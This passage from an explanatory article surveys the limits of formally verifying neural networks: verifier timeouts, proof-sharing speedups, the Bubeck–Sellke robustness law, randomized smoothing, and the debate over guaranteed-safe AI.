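Writing the software no longer seems to be the main obstacle. A two-person team used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to build the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It combines several known techniques and settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner.

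Verification can also be too slow for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for six certified networks, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, and these failures alone took nearly 35 days of computing. Here are the two networks for CIFAR-10 with an allowed change of 2/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided for lack of time |
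|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be stable, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the other network.

A better verifier can't prove a property that is false. On three networks that recognize traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties tested, and α,β-CROWN found real counterexamples to 36 of them.

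### Reusing one proof for many questions

Many verification questions about the same image are similar. For example, checking whether changing any three pixels of a 28 × 28 image could alter its label involves about 80 million sets of three pixels. A proof that allows 100 chosen pixels to change covers all 161,700 sets of three among them, but many such proofs are still needed.

Proof sharing is meant to save work by reusing part of an earlier proof. The verifier stores a template, a box of neuron values in a middle layer for which the remaining layers have already been proven to produce the right label. For each new proof, it computes bounds up to that layer. If these bounds fit inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

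Das and colleagues investigated the limits of this idea. A template must contain the bounds from many questions, so any neuron that is undecided for one question is also undecided in the template. If different questions leave different neurons undecided, the template leaves all of them undecided and becomes too loose to prove anything.

Their cost model also implies a limit on the speedup. With a template after layer 2 of a seven-layer network, every question must still pass through two layers. Even if every question matched the template and the lookup took no time, verification would be at most 3.5 times as fast.

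The measured gains were smaller. Das and colleagues ran up to 750,000 queries per network on twelve networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. An earlier reuse strategy made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. Their method, FastCert, first runs 200 sample queries to decide whether to use templates and where to place them. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier strategy. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, no query matched a template under either strategy.

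Savings like these help someone with thousands of similar queries, but a constant-factor reduction cannot offset computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Smooth networks may have to be large

One response to all these limits is to use smaller networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that makes this less attractive. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training points with d inputs each, and fits them more closely than the noise would justify. Then, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

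√(nd/p).

The theorem assumes that the parameters have reasonable sizes and that the inputs are suitably spread out, for example evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. In d dimensions, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K takes almost all its values within about K/√d of their average, so the chance that it matches random noise in the labels at n points is roughly exp(−nd/K²). Training can choose among many functions, but a network with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) substantially different ones. A match is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/K², which means that K is at least about √(nd/p). These estimates leave out constants and logarithms.

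A network needs only about n parameters to fit n points in d dimensions, but about nd to fit them smoothly. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that real images have a lower effective dimension because neighbouring pixels are related, which would reduce this number. For a given dataset, dividing the number of parameters by 100 raises the lower limit on K tenfold.

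Together with the results on verification, this suggests that a network large enough to pass smoothly through its training points may be too large to verify. This is an inference, not a theorem. Verification time depends on the number of undecided neurons as well as on network size, and a high global Lipschitz constant may come from a region that never matters in practice.

Engineers can also avoid the conditions of the theorem. The ACAS Xu tables contain no random noise and have only five inputs, so the theorem does not imply that a small network trained on them must be steep. When the labels are noisy, a network that does not fit them too closely can stay smooth, but it will have some error at the training points.

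### Adding noise instead of proving bounds

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for classifiers of almost any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier, which outputs the label the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

If the network gives the top label with probability at least P, where P is above one half, the smoothed label cannot change within a straight-line distance of

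σ·Φ⁻¹(P)

of the input. Φ⁻¹(P) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability P. For σ = 0.25 and P = 0.99, the safe distance is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

Nobody can compute P exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, the method cannot certify a distance above about 3.8σ with this many samples.

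The method only has to run the network, so the number of layers and undecided neurons doesn't matter. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images within a distance of 0.5. In 2026, LipNeXt's deterministic guarantee covered 41.2% within about 0.14. If all 150,528 values in an image change by the same amount, a distance of 0.5 allows each to move by only about a third of one brightness step.

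The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. In the running example, if we average the bump network's numerical outputs in the same way with σ = 0.1, a spike of height 2 narrowed to t = 0.0001 adds less than 0.001 to the average. The spike is still present in the original network. The average also no longer fits the training points exactly, because at x = 0 it is about 0.04 instead of 0.

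### The dispute over large AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees can ever cover the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such guarantees should be a goal of AI safety research. Its framework has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

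Supporters can accept that nobody will soon verify a network with a trillion weights. An AI system could instead write a program or plan along with a proof about it, and a small, trusted checker could examine the proof. Supporters also expect AI systems to help write the models and specifications.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such proofs could give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and faster verifiers would not make that model more accurate. He argues that models of complex things such as living bodies are nowhere near detailed or accurate enough for such guarantees.

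The competition results are strong evidence that present methods can't prove useful properties of a large language model's weights. They have little bearing on proofs about programs that such a model writes, because those programs can be small and designed for verification. Dickson's objection applies to both kinds of proof. Even in Bak and Tran's highly simplified model of two aircraft, the safety proof for fast drones needed millions of cases.
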